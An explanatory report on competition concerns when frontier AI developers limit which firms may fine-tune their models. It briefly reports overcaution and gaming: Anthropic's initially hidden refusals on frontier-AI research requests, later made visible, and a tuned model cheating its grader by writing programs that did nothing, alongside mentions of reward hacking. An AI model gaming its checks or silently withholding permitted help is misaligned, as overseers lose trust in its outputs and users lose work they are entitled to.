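# Antitrust and competition concerns when frontier AI developers choose which firms may customize their models

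## What is a customized frontier model, and who may make one?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs on their own servers or a partner's and sell access through an API, which connects the model to the customer's software. Most customers use the model unchanged, but some want to customize it, which means changing its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes, to suit their own purposes. Since the weights never leave the servers, a customer can customize a model only if the developer or the cloud company hosting it provides a way.

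Developers offer customized frontier models sparingly, and some only by invitation. They can justify this caution on safety grounds, because further training can remove a model's safeguards. They also have a commercial interest in it, because many of them sell coding agents, legal tools and other products that compete with what their customers build. If a company has power over something its rivals need, competition law (called antitrust law in the US) limits its freedom to choose who gets it. Enforcers include the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

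Permission to use a model differs from permission to retrain it, and most of the disputes on record concern only use. For example, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the US government had cleared. That restriction governed who could query the model and did not address customization.

### How training changes a model

Prompting is the cheapest way to fit a model to a job. The customer writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and sends them with each question. With retrieval, the customer's software also searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights, and anyone with an ordinary API account can use both.

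Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on the customer's own examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the answer the customer wants, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each successive piece of that answer more probable. Google Cloud, which sells tuning of Google's Gemini models, suggests about 100 examples or more and recommends the method for tasks such as classification or writing in a fixed format. Often the training leaves the original weights unchanged and produces a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The server combines the adapter with the original weights when that customer's requests arrive, and the customer never receives a copy of the model.

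In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores answers. The model learns from these scores rather than by copying supplied answers. OpenAI's guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, explains that the system samples several answers to each question, runs the grader on them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Microsoft (2026) uses a question about the capital of France to show how the data differ from those used in supervised fine-tuning. A supervised file includes "Paris" in the conversation as the reply to imitate, while a reinforcement file puts it in a separate field, where the grader uses it to check the model's answer.

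A firm that sells contract-review software to lawyers might want a model to read a clause from the other side's draft and decide whether the client should accept it, reject it or send it to a lawyer. With prompting, the firm describes the client's policy in the instructions. With retrieval, its software adds the client's standard clause on the same subject. For supervised fine-tuning, the firm would collect a few hundred clauses, each with a senior lawyer's note, and training would push the model toward writing similar notes.

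For reinforcement fine-tuning, the firm might use 200 clauses on which its lawyers have already recorded the right verdict and the reasons. Suppose the grader gives half a point for the verdict and half for the explanation, the same split OpenAI's guide uses in an example on security questionnaires. The model produces four answers to a clause that caps liability, and they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5. In a common version of the algorithm, the update raises the probability of the above-average answer and lowers that of the below-average one, while the two average answers have no effect. After many such updates, the model handles liability caps in the way these lawyers reward. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the documentation for its own service, links to a sample dataset and graders for matching legal clauses.

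According to OpenAI, the method requires that qualified experts agree on what a good answer is and that the model succeed at least sometimes, since a model that always fails gives the training nothing to reinforce. Lucky guesses should not earn high scores, so a grader that checked only the three-way verdict on a clause would be a poor one. Microsoft also warns of reward hacking, where scores rise while the answers get worse because the model has learned to exploit a gap in the grader.

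If good prompting worked as well as customization, a firm shut out of customization would lose little. The evidence on this is patchy and comes largely from companies with something to sell. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a business-software company whose proprietary programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11 percent of C3 AI's internal coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed around 60 percent, but took roughly two minutes per response. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal information, tried simple fine-tuning of commercial models and found that they got better at the target tasks but worse at others. *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, an article in Lorica's newsletter Gradient Flow, puts the gain from specialized models at 10 to 30 percentage points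 on well-defined tasks, based on examples that people described to the author. None of these figures measures what reinforcement fine-tuning of a frontier model would add, but they make it likely that customization is commercially valuable for narrow, high-volume work that someone can check, such as contract review.

### Who can customize what in December 2026

Microsoft has the clearest invitation-only offer. Its documentation of June 2026 lists two OpenAI models for reinforcement fine-tuning in Foundry, a service on its Azure cloud. One is o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, which has no special conditions. The other is GPT-5, from August 2025, which Microsoft marks as generally available, a label that normally means any customer can buy it. In a footnote, however, Microsoft describes access to GPT-5 tuning as "gated and available by invitation only" and directs interested customers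 to their Microsoft account team. The documentation gives no criteria for an invitation and no reason for the restriction.

OpenAI first offered reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private beta, announced on 6 October 2025, according to youngju.dev (2026), a developer's blog. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. The best-documented vetted tier, meaning a service open only to customers whom the developer or its cloud partner has approved or invited, now covers a model that is more than a year old.

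OpenAI's own service used to be open to almost anyone. The company opened GPT-3.5 to self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, by OpenAI's count. When reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini arrived in 2025, VentureBeat described it as easy and affordable even for independent developers. OpenAI is now closing the service in steps:

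- Since 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run fine-tuning cannot start.
- Since 2 July 2026, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days cannot train new ones.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs.

Models that customers have already trained keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day can therefore use it through OpenAI's standard API for about a week. OpenAI invites customers who need longer to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, which it may provide "in some cases".

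OpenAI's stated reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning is falling demand, not safety. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes its email to developers, which says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones did, that prompting has become cheaper and faster, and that as a result "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Sawers was writing for Tessl, a company that sells tools for the work around a model, but the practitioners he cites broadly agree. One of them, Laurie Voss of the monitoring company Arize, says a small elite, including coding-tool companies such as Cursor and Cognition, trains more than ever, while everybody else has moved to prompts and tools.

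OpenAI's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because OpenAI shaped the demand it was measuring. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared developers in November 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, and found that OpenAI offered fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Customers who must choose between a tuned older model and an untuned new one will often take the new one, even if they would have paid to tune it. Google was adding tuning services during the same months. These facts do not show that OpenAI's reason is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that is not the real one.

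Microsoft has been slower to end fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) promised in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that customers could keep training the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini until those base models retire, and could use the tuned versions for another year. Training of GPT-4o would also continue until at least the end of September 2026, but after the base model retires, only firms that had become fine-tuning customers by 31 March could still train it.

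When OpenAI closes fine-tuning to all outsiders, no customer gains an advantage over another, but outsiders can still complain that only OpenAI can train its models for its own applications. When a developer keeps fine-tuning available only to selected firms, those firms' rivals can complain too, and the developer has to explain how it chose.

It is unclear which of the two OpenAI is heading for, because it has also made custom models for customers it selected. According to McKay's *OpenAI Announces New Fine-Tuning Features, Expands Custom Model Program*, its Custom Models program dates from its first developer conference in 2023 and had attracted dozens of customers by April 2024. OpenAI described it as a chance for "selected organizations" to work with its researchers on every step of training a GPT-4 model, with exclusive access to the result. It aimed the program at fields with private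 datasets of at least billions of tokens (words or parts of words). In April 2025, OpenAI announced the Pioneers Program, for which it said it was choosing a handful of startups in fields such as law, finance and healthcare (OpenAI, 2025). Its researchers would use reinforcement fine-tuning to help each startup build custom models for three purposes.

Public records do not show whether either program still takes customers. The closure notice covers only the self-serve platform, so bespoke work could continue. If it does, a service that was open will be limited to selected customers from January 2027. Anthropic seems to have no public program of this sort, though it could have private arrangements.

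Anthropic has offered less customization than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's comparison listed only one option, supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Sawers still counted Claude on Bedrock among the managed fine-tuning services in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, Amazon sets the retirement schedule for models on Bedrock, so it controls how long this option lasts. There appears to be no documented offer to fine-tune a newer Claude model.

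Google is the most open of the three. In November 2025 its customers could fine-tune models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with safety measures in place. The Future of Life Institute treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's frontier model at that time. This example counts against the view that open customization of a frontier model is out of the question, although it does not show how well the safety measures worked.

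Google took longer to open the next generation, Gemini 3, to tuning. In April 2026, when no Gemini 3 model could be tuned, a customer running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production asked on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to migrate before the shutdown then set for 17 June. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google opened supervised tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.5 Flash as a public preview on 22 June, and tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available shortly after 19 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini models reached the web console in preview during the autumn. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure with no approval step, in which the customer chooses a base model, uploads a file and presses a button.

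These are Flash models, though, and by 19 November Google's security tool CodeMender could already run on a newer-generation model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. None of the three developers seems to have a public offer to customize its newest flagship. A firm that wants a customized model has to choose an older or smaller one, obtain a private arrangement, or use an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone with the computing power can train. *One Year of Tinker* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes one service for training such models.

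### Suppliers that are also competitors

The AI industry has roughly four layers. Chip designers such as Nvidia supply the processors. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train and run models. Application companies build products on the models, and competition lawyers call these products downstream. The contract-review firm is in this last layer.

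Few of the large companies operate in only one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, develops Gemini and sells applications. Anthropic distributes Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It worked with all three on the security arrangements in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), even though Google sells a competing model. This overlap can make it hard for a customer who is turned away to tell which company made the decision. For example, Microsoft's account teams handle requests to tune GPT-5, which is OpenAI's model.

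The most important overlap here is between models and applications. A developer that offers both supplies application companies and competes with them. The menu on Anthropic's *Tribe AI Q and A* page lists the Claude Platform, on which other companies build, next to Claude Code, Claude Security and an offering for legal departments. In August 2026, Google Cloud's chief executive announced an application for capital markets and corporate banking (Kurian, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services*), where some of Google's model customers also seek business.

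In *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, a talk published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the president of Harvey, a legal software company, called competing with the frontier labs "an unfair game" for a company in the application layer. He was talking about money and research staff, and did not accuse anyone of withholding access. Gradient Flow lists a supplier's entry into its customer's market among the events that push companies toward models of their own.

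Selling to a company while competing with it is lawful and common, as supermarkets do with their own brands. Whether it becomes a legal problem depends on a few concepts, each of which corresponds to something in the contract-review firm's situation.

The relevant market is the set of products that customers treat as close substitutes. If a law firm could train an open-weight model that served its lawyers as well as a tuned GPT-5, both models would belong in the same market. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Authorities measure it within the relevant market, so even a well-known developer can appear to have little market power if that market is defined broadly.

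Foreclosure means weakening rivals by denying them an input or customers, or by giving them access on worse terms. A developer could foreclose a rival by refusing to let it fine-tune a model, or by making it wait a year. A refusal to deal is a decision not to supply another company, or to supply it only on terms that amount to refusal. Self-preferencing means giving one's own downstream product better access or treatment than competing products get. For example, a developer might tune its newest model for its own contract tool and offer outsiders an old one.

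How these concepts apply depends on what the developer did before it said no and on whom it said no to. Three test cases separate the possibilities:

1. **Invitation only.** The developer has never offered customization openly. It picks its customers, and the contract-review firm is not among them. Microsoft's GPT-5 offer has this form.
2. **Withdrawal.** The firm has been customizing the model for some time. It launches a product that competes with the developer's own and then loses access, while other customers keep theirs. OpenAI's closure does not fit this case, because it applies to rivals and non-rivals alike.
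3. **No-rivals condition.** The developer sells customization to everyone except firms with products that compete with its own. The contract-review firm could buy it until the developer began selling to lawyers, or until the firm moved into a field where the developer was already selling.

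## Does vetting favour large companies?

Vetting probably favours large companies, though the public record suggests that being known to the developer matters at least as much as size. A developer can end up with large customers without preferring them. If every applicant goes through the same review, applying takes about the same effort however much a firm stands to gain from customization, so firms with little to gain, which tend to be smaller, stop applying.

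### What a review costs and who drops out

To get access, a firm first has to find someone to ask. In May, Microsoft (2026) told new customers to request GPT-5 tuning through its online model catalog. In its June documentation, it tells interested customers to contact their Microsoft account team instead. Cloud companies usually assign account managers to customers who spend heavily, and those managers have good reason to tell them about a new service. A firm that signed up with a credit card may have no account manager to contact.

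The firm then has to show that it can be trusted. Microsoft does not say what its reviewers check, but they may well look for what corporate buyers ask of suppliers, such as an outside security audit and a lawyer who can negotiate the contract. A bank already has these, while the contract-review firm may have to pay for them for a single project.

Reviews also take up the developer's staff time. If checking an applicant takes an engineer a week regardless of the applicant's size, a week spent on a bigger spender brings in more revenue. A developer short of engineers will therefore tend to review its biggest customers first, even if safety is its only reason for having a review.

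In this invented example, five firms are considering applying to customize a model, and the review would cost each of them $60,000 in staff time, audits and legal fees. That is 2 percent of the benefit for a bank that expects customization to bring in $3 million, but 60 percent for a contract-review firm that expects $100,000. A firm pays for the review even if it is rejected, so it applies only if the benefit multiplied by its chance of approval exceeds the cost. If every firm has a 50 percent chance, the bank's expected benefit is $1.5 million and it applies, while the contract-review firm's is $50,000 and it does not.

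| Firm | Benefit | Applies at $5,000? | At $60,000? | At $150,000? | At $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $3,000,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer | $800,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software company | $250,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contract-review firm | $100,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Translation agency | $40,000 | Yes | No | No | No |

If the review costs $60,000, the contract-review firm doesn't apply, because an even chance of gaining $100,000 is worth only $50,000. If it knew it would pass, it would apply and gain $40,000 after paying for the review. Publishing the criteria could therefore lead the firm to apply without making the review any cheaper.

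The two firms that drop out at $60,000 account for $140,000 of the $4.19 million all five could gain, or about 3 percent. A developer looking only at its revenue might not notice their absence. The harm to competition could be proportionally larger, because companies that challenge established ones usually start small.

The developer could keep the $60,000 review for risky uses and add a $5,000 review for low-risk ones, such as sorting contract clauses. If the two firms that did not apply qualified for the cheaper review, all five would apply, and the contract-review firm's cost would fall to 5 percent of its benefit. The developer would still have to test the finished models, because training can weaken safeguards even when its purpose is harmless.

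No developer has published what such a review costs applicants, but the training can be cheap. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens, Nairametrics (2024) reported. At that price, three passes over 300 clauses of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $22.50, so even a modest review could cost a small firm more than the training. Reinforcement fine-tuning can cost much more, and Microsoft automatically pauses a job when the bill reaches $5,000.

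### How long a head start lasts

Firms with early access can gain a lot. ZenML's *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Production AI Agents* summarizes an OpenAI presentation on a version of reinforcement fine-tuning in which the model uses the customer's own software tools during training. AI Engineer published a talk on the same work by two members of OpenAI's fine-tuning team. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, improved its agent's choice of files by 5 percent with 100 training examples and by 10 percent with 1,000. Mako trained GPT-5 to write low-level programs for new graphics chips, using about 100 prompts, and beat the best existing results by 72 percent. These are a supplier's success stories, so they are weak evidence of what the average customer would gain.

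The trained model lasts only until the developer retires the base model, but what the customer learned in making it can last longer. OpenAI says a customer can keep its tools and grader, pick a newer base model from a menu and train again. Mako's model at first cheated its grader, for instance by writing programs that did nothing, and fixing this involved reading through the model's attempts and identifying seven kinds of cheating. A competitor that gets access a year later may have to discover these kinds of cheating for itself.

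Two of OpenAI's rules have also favoured early customers, whatever their size. In November 2023 OpenAI said it would let developers apply to fine-tune GPT-4 if they were already fine-tuning GPT-3.5. As OpenAI closes its self-serve platform in stages, active customers keep access the longest.

However, a much better base model can erase the lead of a firm that customized early. A later entrant that only prompts the new model may do as well as an earlier one with a fine-tuned old model, which is roughly OpenAI's case for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj discuss how early leads among model developers might grow as user feedback improves the leading models, but they consider it too early to say that this will happen. A similar feedback loop could help a developer's customer if its better product attracts more users and therefore provides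 more training examples, but nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### What applicants have to reveal

For reinforcement fine-tuning, the contract-review firm would upload its lawyers' verdicts and its grader. Anyone who held both would have much of what makes its product good. The firm may also have to describe its plans before it knows whether the developer will accept it. OpenAI's application form for its Pioneers Program included the prompt "Tell us about what you're building".

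An AI developer that vets applicants may sell a product that competes with theirs, or decide to sell one later. In 2023, OpenAI promised custom-model customers that it would not reuse their proprietary data "in any other context". That promise is broad, but it is less clear whether it covers what staff learn from reading applications, such as which legal tasks firms will pay to automate. A rejected applicant will have told OpenAI about its business without getting a custom model.

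Technical measures can reduce the exposure somewhat. Microsoft has been testing graders that run on a server the customer chooses and return a score, which would let the contract-review firm keep its grading code private. Microsoft's system would still have the training questions and the score for each answer.

The fear of being copied works like an extra fee for applying. In the invented example, suppose the contract-review firm thinks that applying adds a 5 percent chance of losing a $1 million business to the developer. That expected loss of $50,000, plus the $60,000 review, exceeds the $100,000 benefit, so the firm doesn't apply even if approval is certain. The bank has much less to fear because it wants the model for internal use. The fear therefore mainly affects application companies, which are also the customers most likely to compete with the developer. There seems to be no documented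 case of a developer copying an applicant's plans in this way, but the possibility alone can deter firms.

### Who gets in

No developer publishes approval rates for customization. The public can see only the names of customers that developers chose to advertise, and has no information about the firms they turned down or those that never applied.

Large organizations dominate the programs in which the supplier's engineers do much of the work. In June 2026, Microsoft's engineers were providing its Frontier Tuning service in private preview to customers including Land O'Lakes, EY, Bristol Myers Squibb, Pearson, McKinsey and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI initially described its Custom Models program as "very limited (and expensive)". One early customer was SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company with more than 30 million subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing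 improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), tuning GPT-4 for SK Telecom improved the model's summaries of customer conversations by 35 percent.

Some prices would exclude small firms without any vetting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*, which relays reporting by The Information, lists the US Department of Defense and the ride-hailing company Grab as clients of OpenAI's consulting business. The fee covers building applications as well as adapting models, so it is not the price of fine-tuning alone. Amazon charges $100,000 a year for Nova Forge, which lets companies add their own data while Amazon's Nova models are still in training (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In the invented example, that fee would use up the contract-review firm's whole benefit. Some smaller companies do pay, however. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and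 next-gen chips* (2025) lists Cosine, which makes coding agents, as an early customer alongside Sony, Reddit and Booking.com.

Nearly all the companies named as users of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning are start-ups, which is evidence against a simple preference for large companies. VentureBeat listed Accordance AI, Ambience Healthcare and Harvey as early users in 2025. For the version that uses customers' tools, ZenML's summary lists Cognition, Cosine, Mako, Ambience, Rogo and Genspark. The Pioneers Program also began with start-ups.

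Several of these firms appear more than once. Harvey worked with OpenAI on a custom case-law model before becoming an early user of reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI says that Harvey had already tried public fine-tuning and retrieval and found them too limited. OpenAI's researchers then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of legal material, and lawyers preferred its answers over those of GPT-4 97 percent of the time. Ambience was an early user of both forms of reinforcement fine-tuning, and Cosine is on both OpenAI's and Amazon's lists. The repetition suggests that a firm that has been selected once finds it easier to be selected again. It could also mean that these firms are unusually good at training models, or that suppliers like to advertise the same successes.

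Large firms would probably be overrepresented even in a program that accepted every firm that asked, because they use AI more. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* shows the same pattern in data up to August. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same Census survey, found that use reached 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

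The overall level of AI use is much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys from late 2025 and found estimates ranging from 18 percent of firms in the Census survey to 78 percent in an Atlanta Fed survey that gives more weight to firms with more employees. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises that estimate only to 32 percent, so the surveys must differ in other ways too. They measure AI use in general, not customization.

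Customization probably attracts heavy users even without an invitation requirement. Microsoft says that hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, an average of at least two billion tokens each, though a few very large accounts may raise that average. Even so, a customer list full of big spenders would not by itself show that a developer had favoured them.

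### Are large firms safer customers?

A developer could reply that it has good reason to start with large firms. They are easy to identify and usually insured, and they have contracts and a reputation to lose. If a customized model causes harm, the developer knows whom to call and can expect that the customer could pay damages. Azoulay and his co-authors suggest that AI companies with proven safety systems may have a credibility advantage in testing and audits. The same reasoning could apply to customers, since a firm with a working compliance department needs less checking.

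A firm's size is only a rough guide to the risk it poses. A ten-person company can prove its identity and buy insurance, while a bank with 50,000 employees has more people who could misuse a model or lose a password. A security certificate is evidence of how a firm protects its data, but not of what its training examples will do to the model. Filtering by size may be sensible in the first month of a new service, but it is harder to defend after a year, when the developer has had time to check firms individually.

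Developers sometimes widen access after a limited release. OpenAI announced its experimental program for GPT-4 fine-tuning in November 2023 and was selling GPT-4o fine-tuning openly nine months later. The Decoder reported in December 2024 that OpenAI was admitting organizations to a research program for reinforcement fine-tuning, and by May 2025 developers could use the method on o4-mini. Microsoft limited Copilot Tuning, a service for customizing agents in its office software, to a small group of customers and planned to extend access in April 2026.

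Access to GPT-5 customization has opened more slowly. Microsoft still required an invitation eight months after OpenAI announced the private beta. Microsoft remained interested in small customers during that time. *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced half-price training for developers willing to use spare capacity and added open-weight models that anyone could tune, but made tool-using reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available only on request. That restriction could reflect caution about releasing a powerful method, or a shortage of computing power or engineers. Microsoft has not said which.

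Records of individual applications would help to distinguish favouritism from these explanations. They would need to show each applicant's size, security arrangements and intended use, and whether the developer competes with it or has invested in it. Suppose 50 large firms and 10 small ones apply, and the developer approves 40 of the large firms and 8 of the small ones. Both groups have an 80 percent approval rate, so the gap in numbers arose before anyone applied, as we would expect if fixed costs deter small firms from applying. Some bias could still be hidden, because the small firms that do apply may be unusually strong. If the developer instead approves 40 large firms but only 2 small ones, and the small firms have similar uses and equally good security, the applicants' costs cannot explain the difference.

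Waiting times also matter, because a developer can approve a rival but delay its access until the rival has lost its head start. The most informative comparison would be between firms that compete with the developer and firms of the same size and risk that don't.

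## Can a developer use access to favour its own products?

A developer can favour its own products by refusing a rival, making it wait or giving it a weaker model, but this is profitable only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the developer. Since June 2025, Anthropic has three times cut off access to Claude for a competitor or a company that a competitor was about to buy. Those cases concerned ordinary use of the model. There seems to be no documented case of a developer refusing customization because the applicant was a rival.

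### When refusing a rival pays

Economists test for foreclosure by asking whether a supplier could harm a rival by withholding what it sells, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer, so that customers pay more or get worse products. Competition authorities use this test most often when a supplier wants to merge with one of its customers, but the reasoning applies to any supplier that competes with the firms it supplies.

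How much a developer can harm a rival depends on which other models the rival can buy. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), an application company that loses one leading model can currently switch to another that is about as good. Brookings also warns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are moving toward the same business customers and might all exclude the same firms.

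A developer profits from refusing to supply a rival if it earns more from the sales it wins than it loses by refusing. In a hypothetical example, a developer sells its own contract-review tool and also supplies a customized model to a rival toolmaker for $10 million a year. The developer earns 40 percent on that, so refusing the rival would cost it $4 million a year. The rival has $30 million in annual sales, and the developer would earn 60 percent on any it won, or $18 million if it won them all. Refusal is therefore profitable if more than 4/18, or 22.2 percent, of the rival's sales move to the developer.

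Not all customers who leave the rival will choose the developer. Suppose the rival would lose half its sales without the model, and three-fifths of those would go to the developer. The developer would then gain 30 percent of the rival's sales, earn $5.4 million on them and end up $1.4 million better off.

Now suppose the rival can switch to another company's model that works almost as well, so it loses only a fifth of its sales. The developer wins three-fifths of those lost sales, or 12 percent of the rival's original total. That earns the developer $2.16 million, so refusing access leaves it $1.84 million worse off. It still needs to win 22.2 percent to break even, but far fewer customers have a reason to leave the rival.

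The break-even share itself changes with what the developer gives up:

| What the developer does | Annual profit given up | Share of the rival's sales that must move |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all access | $4 million | 22.2% |
| Refuses customization but sells the rival ordinary access for $6 million | $1.6 million | 8.9% |
| Refuses all access, and customers who pay it $5 million leave in alarm | $6 million | 33.3% |
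| Refuses all access and sells the freed computing power to someone else at the same profit | None | Any |

Refusing a rival only customization costs the developer less than refusing all access, but it also harms the rival less, because the rival can still use the ordinary model. Refusing customization would be profitable mainly where the rival's customers notice the difference between a tuned model and a well-prompted one.

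A developer without enough computing power to serve every customer loses nothing by turning a rival away, so even a small gain for its own product makes refusal worthwhile. The shortage also gives it an innocent reason to refuse, which makes its motives hard for outsiders to judge.

The market for coding tools gives a rough idea of how many customers might move. Brookings cites an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Code, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the independent tool Cursor had roughly equal shares and together more than 70 percent of the market. If Cursor's departing customers had moved to the remaining products in proportion to those shares, Claude Code would have gained about 30 percent of them. With the margins in the invented example, Cursor would have had to lose nearly three-quarters of its sales before a refusal became profitable. The real margins are not public, and a developer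 might accept a loss for a year or two to keep a strong competitor from growing.

The third question is whether customers end up worse off. If ten other companies sell good contract-review tools, law firms can buy from them and the developer can't charge more, but if the rival was the only serious alternative, the developer can raise its price or stop improving its tool. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) are also concerned about innovation. In *AI Neutrality*, which proposes a law requiring equal treatment of similar customers, they argue that start-ups face a threat to their existence if a supplier can cut them off when they become competitors.

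### Disadvantaging a rival without refusing it

Delaying a rival's access costs a developer less than refusing it. In the example, a six-month delay costs the developer $2 million. If the customers who leave the rival during those months sign three-year contracts with the developer, contracts worth $1.1 million a year would bring in about $2 million of profit over their term. The delay would therefore pay for itself once about 3.7 percent of the rival's sales had moved to the developer. A delay is also easy to explain, since a busy developer usually has a queue.

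The developer can also limit outsiders to customizing an older model while its own product teams customize the newest one. Those teams can work with the people who built the model, and they don't have to describe their plans to a competitor first. Some of this advantage is a normal benefit of making both the model and the application, and it may give customers a better product. The advantage becomes a competition concern when the developer could offer outsiders the same access safely and profitably but withholds it to protect its own sales.

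Usage limits work more gradually. A developer can cap the number of training jobs, restrict how many requests a customer sends per minute or answer them more slowly. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that throttling is harder to detect than a cut-off. When computing power is short, any developer with its own applications has to divide it between those applications and its customers. When Anthropic rented a large data centre from SpaceX in May 2026, it eased limits for both Claude Code subscribers and API customers using its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

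Anthropic's security products show how a developer's own application can gain an advantage through ordinary access rules. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, to vetted customers. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the two models' testing and risks, that it would relax the cybersecurity safeguards for vetted customers "in the near future". Its own product Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, already ran on Mythos 5.1 and was on sale to every Claude Enterprise customer.

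A company with a competing scanner and no special access had to build on Fable 5.1 or wait. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason for the difference in access, because a product that proposes patches for a person to review gives its users less freedom than direct access to the model. Anthropic also let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, so competitors could do part of the same work. But a competitor that needed the looser safeguards started later than Anthropic did.

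A developer can even make a model worse at certain tasks without telling the customer. Anthropic planned to do this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which described hidden limits on requests for help with building frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and fine-tuning a small set of weights, so Anthropic was prepared to use a form of customization to make its own model less helpful.

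Many researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic changed the policy, keeping the limits but making them visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", it said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user, while the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

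Anthropic said it imposed the limits for safety, because it feared speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Interconnects described the limits as an attempt to entrench Anthropic's lead. The Next Web (2026) reported that they were meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using the model's full abilities, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave a similar account of Anthropic's motives.

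More than one of these explanations can be true, because a limit on helping other developers slows competitors whatever its purpose. Anthropic's own staff had used the underlying model extensively before its release. However, the filter screened requests by subject, so it could block a university researcher as easily as a competitor, and it would hardly have affected a contract-review firm. It restricted what the model would help with and did not affect who could fine-tune it.

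### What the contracts forbid

The three large developers all restrict competing uses of their models, but not to the same extent. Brookings quoted the relevant clauses in March 2026:

- **Anthropic** forbids customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless it has expressly approved.
- **OpenAI** forbids them to use its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".
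- **Google** forbids them to use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

Brookings concludes that each developer has an explicit policy that lets it disconnect competing applications, but the quoted wording supports this only for Anthropic. Under the OpenAI and Google clauses, the contract-review firm could sell a tool that competes with those companies' own tools as long as it did not develop a competing model. Other terms in their contracts may still let OpenAI and Google end supply. For example, OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time if Cursor changed owners.

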